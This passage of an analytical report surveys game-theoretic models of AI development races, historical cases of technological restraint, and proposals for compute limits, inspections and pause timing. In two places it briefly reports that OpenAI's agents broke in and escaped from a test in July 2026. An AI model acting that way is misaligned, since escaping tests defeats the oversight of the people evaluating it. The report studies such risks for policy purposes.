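That is bad, but better than −10. Each developer should therefore do whatever the other does. If both are waiting, neither has a reason to change. The same is true if both are racing, though they are far worse off. A developer who isn't sure what the rival will do should wait if the chance that the rival will wait is above about 29 per cent. A false belief that the rival is racing, like the Allies' belief about the German bomb, can start a race by itself.

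Changing only the risks changes the best replies:

| Risk with one racer, with two | If the rival waits | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 12% | Wait (5 against −1) | Race (−7.6 against −10) |
| 10%, 20% | Wait (5 against −1) | Wait (−10 against −16) |
| No risk | Race (10 against 5) | Race (5 against 0) |

A developer that waits while its rival races gives up half the prize. In the first row, that half is worth 4.4 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, and waiting lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, which is worth only 2. In the second row, the developer gives up 4 and lowers the risk by 10 points, which is worth 10. The decision depends on how much a developer's own restraint lowers the risk, and the total danger is a poor guide to that.

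The case for waiting also grows stronger as the catastrophe gets worse, as long as waiting lowers the risk at all. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000, those 2 percentage points would be worth 20, and waiting would be the best reply to a racing rival even in the first row. But if one racer were exactly as dangerous as two, waiting would not lower the risk, so it would not be worthwhile however bad the catastrophe was.

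The developers in the example care only about themselves. A developer who races alone in the first row ends up 6 worse off than if it had waited, but makes its rival 15 worse off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this harm to the rival, which the developer ignores, from two other influences on the decision to race, impatience and the contest for the prize. Real developers sometimes consider the harm to others, as Paul Berg did in 1971. Models that leave out this concern tend to make restraint look harder than it is.

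### When the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race in which waiting achieves nothing. Two countries compete to deploy AGI, and the winner takes the whole prize, V. Deploying it costs I. With probability π the AI is safe, and otherwise both countries suffer a loss of D. Their average results are:

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

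The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose deployment costs 1, a catastrophe costs 100 and the AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. A country would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than about 1.1. But deploying the AI loses value on average unless the prize is worth more than 12.2. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", because a country in it deploys the AI even though it expects to lose. If the catastrophe cost 1,000, the region would run from 1.1 to 112, so a worse catastrophe doesn't deter anyone in this model.

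Tan contrasts the decision to deploy AGI with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to hold back. But a country that doesn't deploy AGI still faces the danger from its rival's AGI.

The algebra is right, but it assumes a rival who is ready to deploy an equally dangerous system at the same time. In Tan's model, AI becomes safer with more research time. If one country's restraint led the other to wait even a few months, the risk would fall and the catastrophe would no longer cancel out. Tan replies that the race is already under way, so each side should expect the other to continue.

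History has examples of both situations. When Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the work continued without him. In 1974, few laboratories could do the experiments that worried Berg, so each one that stopped meaningfully reduced the risk and made it easier for the others to stop.

Tan also shows how fear of a catastrophe can make a developer hurry. Suppose a country thinks its own AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has only an 80 per cent chance. Leading then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 points, which adds 10 to the value of leading if the catastrophe would be a loss of 100. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so developers who fear a worse catastrophe have more reason to rush. OpenAI's founders reasoned much like this about Google. But both rivals can believe they are the more careful one, and at least one of them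 must be wrong.

One solution is to share the prize. If the loser were guaranteed half, neither side would gain by deploying first. Tan doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. OpenAI's halt after its agents' break-ins in July 2026 is weak evidence against this view, but the company stayed in the race.

### Four situations for two countries

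*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a more hopeful conclusion from a model in which restraint does lower the risk. Two states compete to build superintelligence. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses is slower, but if it wins there is no such danger. This gives four possible situations:

- Safe Harmony: each state pauses whatever the other does.
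- Trust: each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects a race. The first version of the two-developer example is of this kind.
- Preemption: both states race, even if they know that it may ruin them both.
- Subversion: the state in front pauses, and the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning, how far ahead the leader is, how much more the winner gains than the loser, and how uncertain the race is. If two states are equally capable, the winner gains everything, and uncertainty is moderate, the paper's formulas imply that both race when a catastrophe is less than about 0.8 times as bad as winning is good. Between 0.8 and 2.2 times, they need trust to pause, and above 2.2 both pause. With less uncertainty, these thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9.

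Most people would say that human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as winning is good. If so, two equal governments that believed in the 15 per cent risk should both pause, even if they didn't trust each other. The paper suggests that they don't pause because they still don't think losing control would be bad enough to justify it. It cites opinion polls, open letters and new government safety institutes as signs that this is changing. These show concern, but they don't show that any government is ready to give up a lead.

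Oddly, a state that "pauses" in the model can still win, so it is in effect a very careful competitor. At moderate uncertainty, it beats an equal rival that is racing about 32 per cent of the time. If a paused state could not win, its restraint would not reduce the danger from the racing state, and racing would be the best reply however bad the catastrophe, which is Tan's result. The two papers disagree mainly about whether a country that holds back can still affect what happens.

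### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the earliest of these models, describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, but has no option to wait. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

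If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, every team chooses:

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

The level can't go above 1. Here n is the number of teams, μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, and e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With two teams and both e and μ set at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Increasing the number of teams to five raises the chance to 80 per cent, while keeping two teams and halving e lowers it to zero.

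Surprisingly, this race becomes more dangerous when the two teams learn how capable they both are. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader who sees a close competitor cuts corners to stay ahead. In the 1940s, by contrast, the Allies hurried partly because they knew so little about Germany's progress. Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't allow a team to discover that its rival has stopped and then stop too.

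*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In the paper's model, two firms face a growing danger as they advance their technology, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Once the danger is high enough relative to the profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

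If the firms can see at once when a rival stops, they never go beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that the other will follow. Both may race until there is a disaster if they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or if each thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. Better monitoring can make things worse for a while, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped first.

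Geoffrey Irving's plan for a company to pause alone and see who follows also depends on rivals noticing the pause and believing it. They may not believe it, just as many Soviet officials never believed that the United States had given up biological weapons.

People don't always behave like the players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants often chose unsafe development even when it put them at considerable personal risk. Their choices depended on whether they were ahead or behind and on what their rivals had done, while their general attitude to risk was a weak predictor. These findings are only suggestive because they come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, but they fit the history of arms races reasonably well.

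### How long an agreement can last

An agreement between two countries to pause may become harder to keep over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines a leading country six months ahead of a follower. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. If the follower secretly restarts, it needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its original lag because it had been learning mostly from the leader, and it has less left to learn as it catches up. The leader therefore has up to 12 months to find out and restart.

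But both countries keep adding computer chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months. A secret programme started after one year of honest restraint could catch up in 8.6 months, and one started after two years could do so in 5.7 months, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

With less time to respond, the countries need more inspections, and neither will pay more for inspections than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating (before paying for inspections), 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1 from an open race. Inspectors would have to catch only 32 per cent of cheats in time to make cheating unprofitable, since a cheat who is caught ends up in the open race:

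0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

Inspections good enough to achieve this become too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving their cost extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement can't start. If both countries also agree to do the same amount of safety research, and can verify it, the limit is 25.5 months. Countries that are closer in strength have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing capacity as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement at the original cost of inspections.

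These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and assumes that the follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the leader during the pause. But in the same simulation, a leader overtaken in this way still reaches the most advanced level first. Gan's more general point, that a pause gives each side less and less warning if it lets chips pile up, is sounder. There is also a precedent for Gan's assumption that countries will cheat if they don't expect to be caught, since the Soviet Union enlarged its biological weapons programme under a treaty without inspections.

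### Does solving alignment remove a brake?

The two-developer example can show when progress on alignment would make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent if one developer races and 12 per cent if both do, and both are waiting. Alignment researchers then cut these risks by 60 per cent, to 4 and 4.8 per cent. If one developer waits, the other now gets 5.6 from racing and 5 from waiting. If one races, the other gets −0.04 from racing and −4 from waiting. Both therefore race, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 4.8 per cent.

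If the developers had already been racing, the same research would have cut the chance of catastrophe from 12 per cent to 4.8 per cent. If it had removed the danger completely, they would have raced and safely split the prize. The research does harm only if the developers were holding back out of fear and it makes them willing to race before the technology is safe enough.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found the same effect in a more detailed model, in which two rival states are learning to build a weapon. Each can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait until it knows more. The most powerful version is more likely to bring victory, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

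In one example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the rivalry is mild and one state is ahead. If using the most powerful version of the weapon carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent, both states wait for as long as the gap between them lasts. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the leader deploys a weaker version. Below 17 per cent, both states deploy the most powerful version they can. A scientist who lowered the risk from 18 per cent to 16 would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, though large further improvements would make it less likely again. The paper calls this risk compensation, because the states take more chances with a safer weapon.

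Safety research is more likely to help when the rivals are bitter enemies, because they may already be using their most dangerous weapons. Stafford and colleagues suggest that scientists should sometimes hold back small safety improvements until they add up to a large one. This advice is hard to follow because a scientist would have to know where the thresholds were.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh reach almost the opposite conclusion. In their model, safety research determines how capable AI can be without any danger, and this safe level rises steadily. Two firms can keep to it or race ahead and risk a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race and by 5 per cent if both keep to the safe level. Racing adds 5 points of growth, so both firms do better at the safe pace if racing carries a steady risk of disaster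 above 5 per cent a year. If faster safety research raises safe growth to 8 per cent, racing adds only 2 points, and both do better at the safe pace if the yearly risk is above 2 per cent.

Faster safety research therefore reduces what firms give up by holding back. But at middling levels of risk, the firms may still race simply because each expects the other to. In the same model, anything that makes it less dangerous to exceed the safe level encourages racing. "Progress on alignment" could mean methods that let companies safely build more capable AI, which support a careful pace, or methods that only make reckless development a bit less deadly, which weaken the case for caution.

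In Gan's model, safety research can also help by making an agreement to pause workable. Such an agreement depends on the threat to restart if the other side cheats. In a version of the model where a race would probably end in catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so the threat is not believable. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement can then work for a few months.

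The risks of war and of concentrated power would remain even if researchers solved alignment. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds the risk that people gradually hand over decisions to AI systems, even if each system does as it is told. In the two-developer example, a remaining risk of 5 per cent from a lone racer is enough to keep both developers waiting, but they will race if they overlook it. Wei Dai has this worry about problems that leaders don't understand.

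Solving alignment could also make the danger one-sided, because an AI that nobody can control threatens everyone, while one that obeys its owner mainly threatens the owner's enemies. If losing to a rival with an obedient AI were worth −20 instead of 0, a developer who waited while the rival raced would get −28 at a 10 per cent risk. Racing would then be the best response to a racing rival, even if it raised the risk to 20 per cent. Waiting together could still work, but each side would need to trust the other much more.

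The history in this report supports only part of the claim. Fear stopped some recombinant DNA experiments, and containment rules and reassuring evidence let them resume, but the experiments turned out to pose no serious hidden danger. The calculation that the atmosphere would not burn lifted no restraint, because that fear had not delayed the bomb. The AI companies are somewhere in between. Safety work ended OpenAI's September pause, but the pause had lasted less than two weeks. Unless fear starts to hold these companies back for much longer, solving alignment would remove little restraint.

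## Which conditions went with restraint, and which hold for advanced AI

The famous cases are a biased sample, but two research projects have searched more widely for technologies that people delayed or gave up despite having reason to pursue them.

### What wider surveys found

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need much more investigation. Some are inventions nobody thought of for a very long time, such as the flying shuttle, which was invented in 1733 after five thousand years of weaving. Others are technologies that governments gave up, such as weather control after the Vietnam War and "death dust", a radioactive weapon. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect from self-interest alone.

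The usual objection is that people dropped many of these technologies because they were too difficult or expensive. Electric cars, for example, had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s. Maas attributes their decline to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. Poor batteries seem a likelier cause, since they ruled out long journeys. Cases like this are not evidence of how fear affects developers, so the 160 cases are best treated as candidates for further study.

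Jeffrey Heninger applied a stricter test, looking for very valuable technologies that people held back because of possible harm to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises the three cases he investigated:

- Geoengineering: cooling the planet, for example by spreading fine particles in the upper atmosphere, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most research. One of their reasons is that nobody has shown it to be safe, which is hard to do without experiments.
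- Nuclear power: safety rules raised the cost of building an American plant about tenfold, and Italy banned nuclear power altogether. Such decisions have sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
- Human challenge trials: deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Researchers ran the first such trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss at 100,000 to a million lives.

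These cases suggest that social disapproval backed by regulation can hold back even very valuable technologies. Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they have a reason to refuse. A few scientists can also strongly influence a young field. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

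AI Impacts mainly doubts whether anyone in the three cases was strongly tempted. Cleaner air benefits everyone, but a power company can't charge for it, and a drug company might have earned little extra from an earlier vaccine. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily. The cases are also weak evidence about how frightened developers behave, because most of the resistance came from regulators, ethics boards, campaigners and the public.

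### Eight conditions compared

The table lists eight conditions that might explain restraint and compares the main cases in which developers feared their own technology. The entries are judgements, and a reasonable reader could disagree with some of them.

| Condition | Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | US biological weapons, 1969 | Soviet biological weapons, 1971–92 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Flu pause, 2012–13 | Mirror life, 2024–26 | AI companies, 2026 |
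|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened people held the decision | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Few actors or a single funder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| No feared rival | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Low cost of waiting | No | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | For a few weeks |
| Narrow, recognisable line | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
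| Danger that research could settle | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Compliance that others could check | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Stated condition for resuming | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Outcome | Built | Built | Stopped | Expanded | Paused for seven months | Paused for a year | Goal given up | Paused for weeks |

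People had little to lose by waiting in all four cases where they stopped for months or longer. That was not clearly true in any of the three cases where the work went ahead. This comparison is partly circular, because the fact that people stopped is some evidence that they had little to lose. The conditions also tend to occur together, which makes it hard to say which ones mattered. The biologists of 1974, for example, had nearly all of them.

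### Who decides, and how many developers there are

Paul Berg could postpone his own experiment without asking anyone, whereas the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb could only advise Truman. That suggests fear has more effect when the people who feel it make the decision. But Nixon closed a weapons programme whose own scientists had few qualms about it, so restraint doesn't always require frightened developers.

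Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have more control over their technology than Szilard or Oppenheimer had over theirs. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. The harm from releasing an AI model is less direct, because it depends on what other people do with it, but in both cases one person's decision could hurt millions. One person can quickly halt a company's work or restart it. Governments might also take over the decision. Gibbons notes that in February 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In the first Manhattan Project, the scientists who objected had very little influence by the end.

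Having few developers or a single funder seems to matter less for restraint than people often suppose. It helped the recombinant DNA moratorium, but a single government also paid for almost all the work on the American atomic bomb because it wanted the weapon.

Frontier AI still has few developers. In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could build models at or near the frontier. But no single funder could stop them all, and far more money is at stake than in 2023.

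Maas thinks developers found it easier to give up a technology when the path to completing it was long and uncertain, with nothing to sell along the way. Mirror life fits this, but AI companies can sell each new model. He thinks control by a single institution and public aversion also made restraint easier. In 2022 he judged all three conditions weak or absent for AI. Public aversion may have grown since then. In August 2026 the American think tank IFP warned that a backlash could lead to badly reasoned policies such as broad bans on new data centres.

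Open models increase the number of people whose restraint matters. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The files for the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If one developer published a dangerous model, thousands of people could download it, and nobody could verify that they had all deleted it. Szilard had a similar problem in 1939, when a single French laboratory ruined his plan for secrecy.

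### Rivals and the cost of waiting

The biologists of 1974 had no enemy who would gain from their pause, and neither did the scientists who renounced mirror life. The main exception is Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons. He had a very dangerous rival, but he also had nuclear weapons to fall back on. A rival seems to prevent restraint mainly when losing that particular race would seriously harm the loser.

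Many Americans believe that losing the AI race to China would be very harmful. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

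The rival may have a different goal, however. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and were more interested in using AI. If so, the situation resembles the Allies' race to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which was not building one. But Chan was describing the government's aims, and Chinese companies may have different ones. China also already has strong AI companies, so its government could change course faster than wartime Germany could have built a bomb industry.

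In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to continue discussing AI safety and considered a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit that followed ended without a formal agreement on AI. By November the dialogue and an emergency channel were moving forward, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). An emergency channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

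People's beliefs about what they would lose by waiting can matter more than what they would actually lose. Herbert York later argued that the United States could safely have waited to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman did not believe that in 1950. AI companies say they could not sustain a long pause unless their rivals also paused, but nobody has tested this.

Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts, reports only one case in which faster growth followed a pause imposed by an outside event. Some people argue that a long pause in AI would achieve little because it would create an "overhang": ideas and computing power would accumulate, and progress would then leap forward. The scarcity of precedents is a reason to doubt that such a leap is inevitable, though few technologies have had a pause imposed on them.

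### A line that everyone can recognise

The flu researchers of 2012 paused work on one property of one virus, so everyone knew what they had stopped. But a clear limit doesn't guarantee restraint. Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge not to build a hydrogen bomb was just as clear, and nobody adopted it.

Dangerous AI has no such obvious sign. AI Impacts points out that anyone can see early on that a company is building a nuclear power plant, but a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Ideally, developers would have to show that each new system was safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that AI safety is not yet understood well enough for that, and uses the amount of computing that goes into training as a substitute.

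Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted an agreement that would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban is strict enough to prohibit repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

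A limit on computing gets weaker as methods improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a leading developer paused, a secret project with a tenth as much computing could catch up in a little over two years. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a threefold to a sixtyfold improvement each year. At the highest rate, the same project would need less than seven months. A pause would probably slow this progress by reducing the number of researchers and experiments, but AI that does research could speed it up.

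The authorities would therefore have to keep lowering the limit. *Is a pause enforceable?* (Otto and Koopmanschap, 2026) suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, below which training runs are too small to catch.

IFP would set thresholds for particular uses of AI to automate AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to shift staff and computing power to safety work or to spreading the AI it already had. These thresholds would track the danger more closely than a count of arithmetic operations does, but someone would still have to choose them, which has proved difficult for gain-of-function research.

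### Whether tests can settle the danger

Recombinant DNA is the best example of research settling how dangerous a technology was, because scientists could test the strain of bacteria that most of them used. The flu experiments are the main counterexample, since estimates of the risk published after the year-long pause differed by a factor of more than a million.

Tests on AI have already revealed dangers, as when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026. Tests are much less useful for showing that a model is safe, because one that finds nothing may have missed the problem. Each new model can also behave in ways its predecessors didn't, whereas a biologist could expect next year's bacteria to be much like this year's. IFP found good evidence that companies are automating AI research, but judged existing evidence a poor guide to how dangerous this would be.

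Barnett makes a related argument about when governments should act. He sorts the ways they could lose the ability to restrain AI by how easy they are to reverse. A country that refuses inspections might later accept them, but people cannot unlearn a better training method. He doubts that anyone will recognise the last safe moment in advance, so he wants governments to start tracking chips now. This argument is reasonable for cheap measures but weaker for a long halt, since the same uncertainty would make it hard to know when to end one.

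### Whether anyone can check

Neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the recombinant DNA moratorium had inspections. Only the moratorium seems to have held, probably because the scientists had little to gain by cheating. Countries racing to build AI would have far more to gain, so they would need a way to check on each other.

The strongest reason for optimism is that chips are physical objects and very hard to make. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Barnett adds that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that inspectors could visit these centres to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras.

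There is a precedent for the scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). The centre compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and concluded that an AI treaty would need a new combination of these mechanisms.

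Finding chips that companies have already sold would be harder than tracking new ones. Scher and colleagues' draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a monitored facility. Many universities and small companies could own a group that large, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Smuggled chips may leave no records at all, and governments might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

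Sceptics also doubt that countries would accept inspections that could expose their companies' secrets. Engineers are working on ways to verify what chips are doing without revealing anything else, but a determined government might still get around these checks. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that nobody needs to wait for this technology, because American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's leading companies, read internal messages and records, and question employees. The companies would lose secrets, but the article argues that rival governments can already steal most of them.

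The article points out that American and Russian inspectors counted each other's nuclear warheads for more than two decades. They could do this without learning how to build a better warhead, but an inspector who reads an AI company's research records might learn how to build a better AI. Carlsmith worries that such knowledge would reach secret projects and shorten how long a pause could safely last.

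Inspectors inside known companies would also miss projects that a government had hidden. AI Frontiers proposes comparing chip makers' sales records with declared data centres, then looking for discrepancies in satellite images and electricity use. But these methods would not reveal a small group working on better algorithms. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly, since few people can do frontier research and a government would struggle to recruit them unnoticed. Interviews would stop working once AI could do that research itself.

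Much of the preparation has barely begun. In August 2026 IFP was still recommending that government and industry build a first fully verifiable data centre. In November *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by Chinese and Western scholars, examined the possibilities and limits of checking AI commitments. The collaboration is encouraging, but neither government has agreed to let the other's inspectors in.

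### When to start again, and how long to wait

Berg and his colleagues promised a meeting within months to reconsider their moratorium, which made it easier to accept. The American renunciation of biological weapons came with no such promise and has lasted far longer. A condition for resuming seems to matter most when people expect to need the technology eventually, as most AI developers do.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a scheme of this kind. If a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work and notify other developers, who would pause related work. They would all resume once they met certain safety thresholds. OpenAI followed a version of this in 2026, alone and on terms it set itself. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would last until superintelligence could be developed safely, which they say might take decades.

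Somebody would have to decide when that moment had come. Within one country, a regulator could examine a company's secrets and keep them from its competitors. Carlsmith doubts that an international body could do the same, because the United States would expect Chinese staff to pass on what they learned, and China would expect the same of American staff. Stopping everyone may therefore be easier than agreeing on who can start again.

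Carlsmith also asks how long a delay is worthwhile, building on a 2026 analysis by Nick Bostrom. Both assume that safe superintelligence could greatly extend people's lives and protect civilisation from other disasters, so each year of delay loses some of those benefits. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75 per cent, die each year. Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1 per cent a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks completely, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than a threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

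Suppose the risk from AI is 10 per cent today and would fall to 7 per cent after one year's delay, 6.5 per cent after two and 6.45 per cent after three. The first year removes 3 percentage points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. The second removes 0.5 points, which is enough if the aim is to protect civilisation but not if it is to prevent deaths among people now alive. The third removes 0.05 points, which is too little for either aim. On this reasoning, developers should go ahead after two years at most, even though the risk would still be 6.5 per cent.

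How fast the risk falls therefore matters more than how large it is. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and finds that a delay of more than a few years is rarely worthwhile, even if the initial risk is 99 per cent. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations. He thinks a well-coordinated world would wait at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, because the first years of safety research would probably reduce the risk considerably.

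Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. Carlsmith's reasoning suggests that a risk of this size is not enough to justify a halt of decades, because the halt would also have to keep reducing the danger. But nobody knows how fast the risk would fall, so someone who expects slow but steady progress on alignment could accept his reasoning and still favour a very long delay.

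The arithmetic also leaves out the harm that enforcement could do. Carlsmith worries most that an international system strong enough to stop secret AI research could give a few governments dangerous power. A poorly designed pause could also let authoritarian countries catch up. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead, forgo some useful AI, risk leaking secrets and create some openings for authoritarian rule, but they think racing would be worse.

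Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably enforce limits on computing for at least a few years. These would also be the most useful years for safety research. He is much less confident about later years, because hidden projects would need less and less computing.

### Do nuclear and biological comparisons mislead?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many critics think the two technologies are too different for such lessons to apply. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from early on. AI also changes faster, and computer chips do not give off radiation that inspectors could detect. Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, but people still disagree about whether AI could cause a comparable disaster.

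Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without providing a model to copy. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, shows the risk of offering a rival an agreement that would make one country's lead permanent. That is fair, but even this lesson applies only if Chinese leaders would see an American proposal on AI much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan. They probably would, since the United States already restricts China's access to chips.

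Some of the differences make AI easier to control than the critics suggest. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker, who argues that checking compliance with an AI agreement could become about as manageable as checking compliance with a nuclear one if countries focused on chips and prepared early. Other differences make AI harder to control, since publishing a model gives everyone the finished product, and nuclear history has no real equivalent.

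Biology is a closer comparison for AI than most past technologies are, because microbes and AI models can both be copied cheaply, and a single release could be enough to cause a disaster. AI Impacts notes that for most past technologies the danger grew with the amount in use, so two nuclear power plants were about twice as risky as one. Rules that stopped most plants therefore prevented most of the harm. If a single AI system could threaten the whole world, rules that stopped most developers would not be enough. The same is true of mirror bacteria, but nobody yet makes money from them, as companies do from AI.
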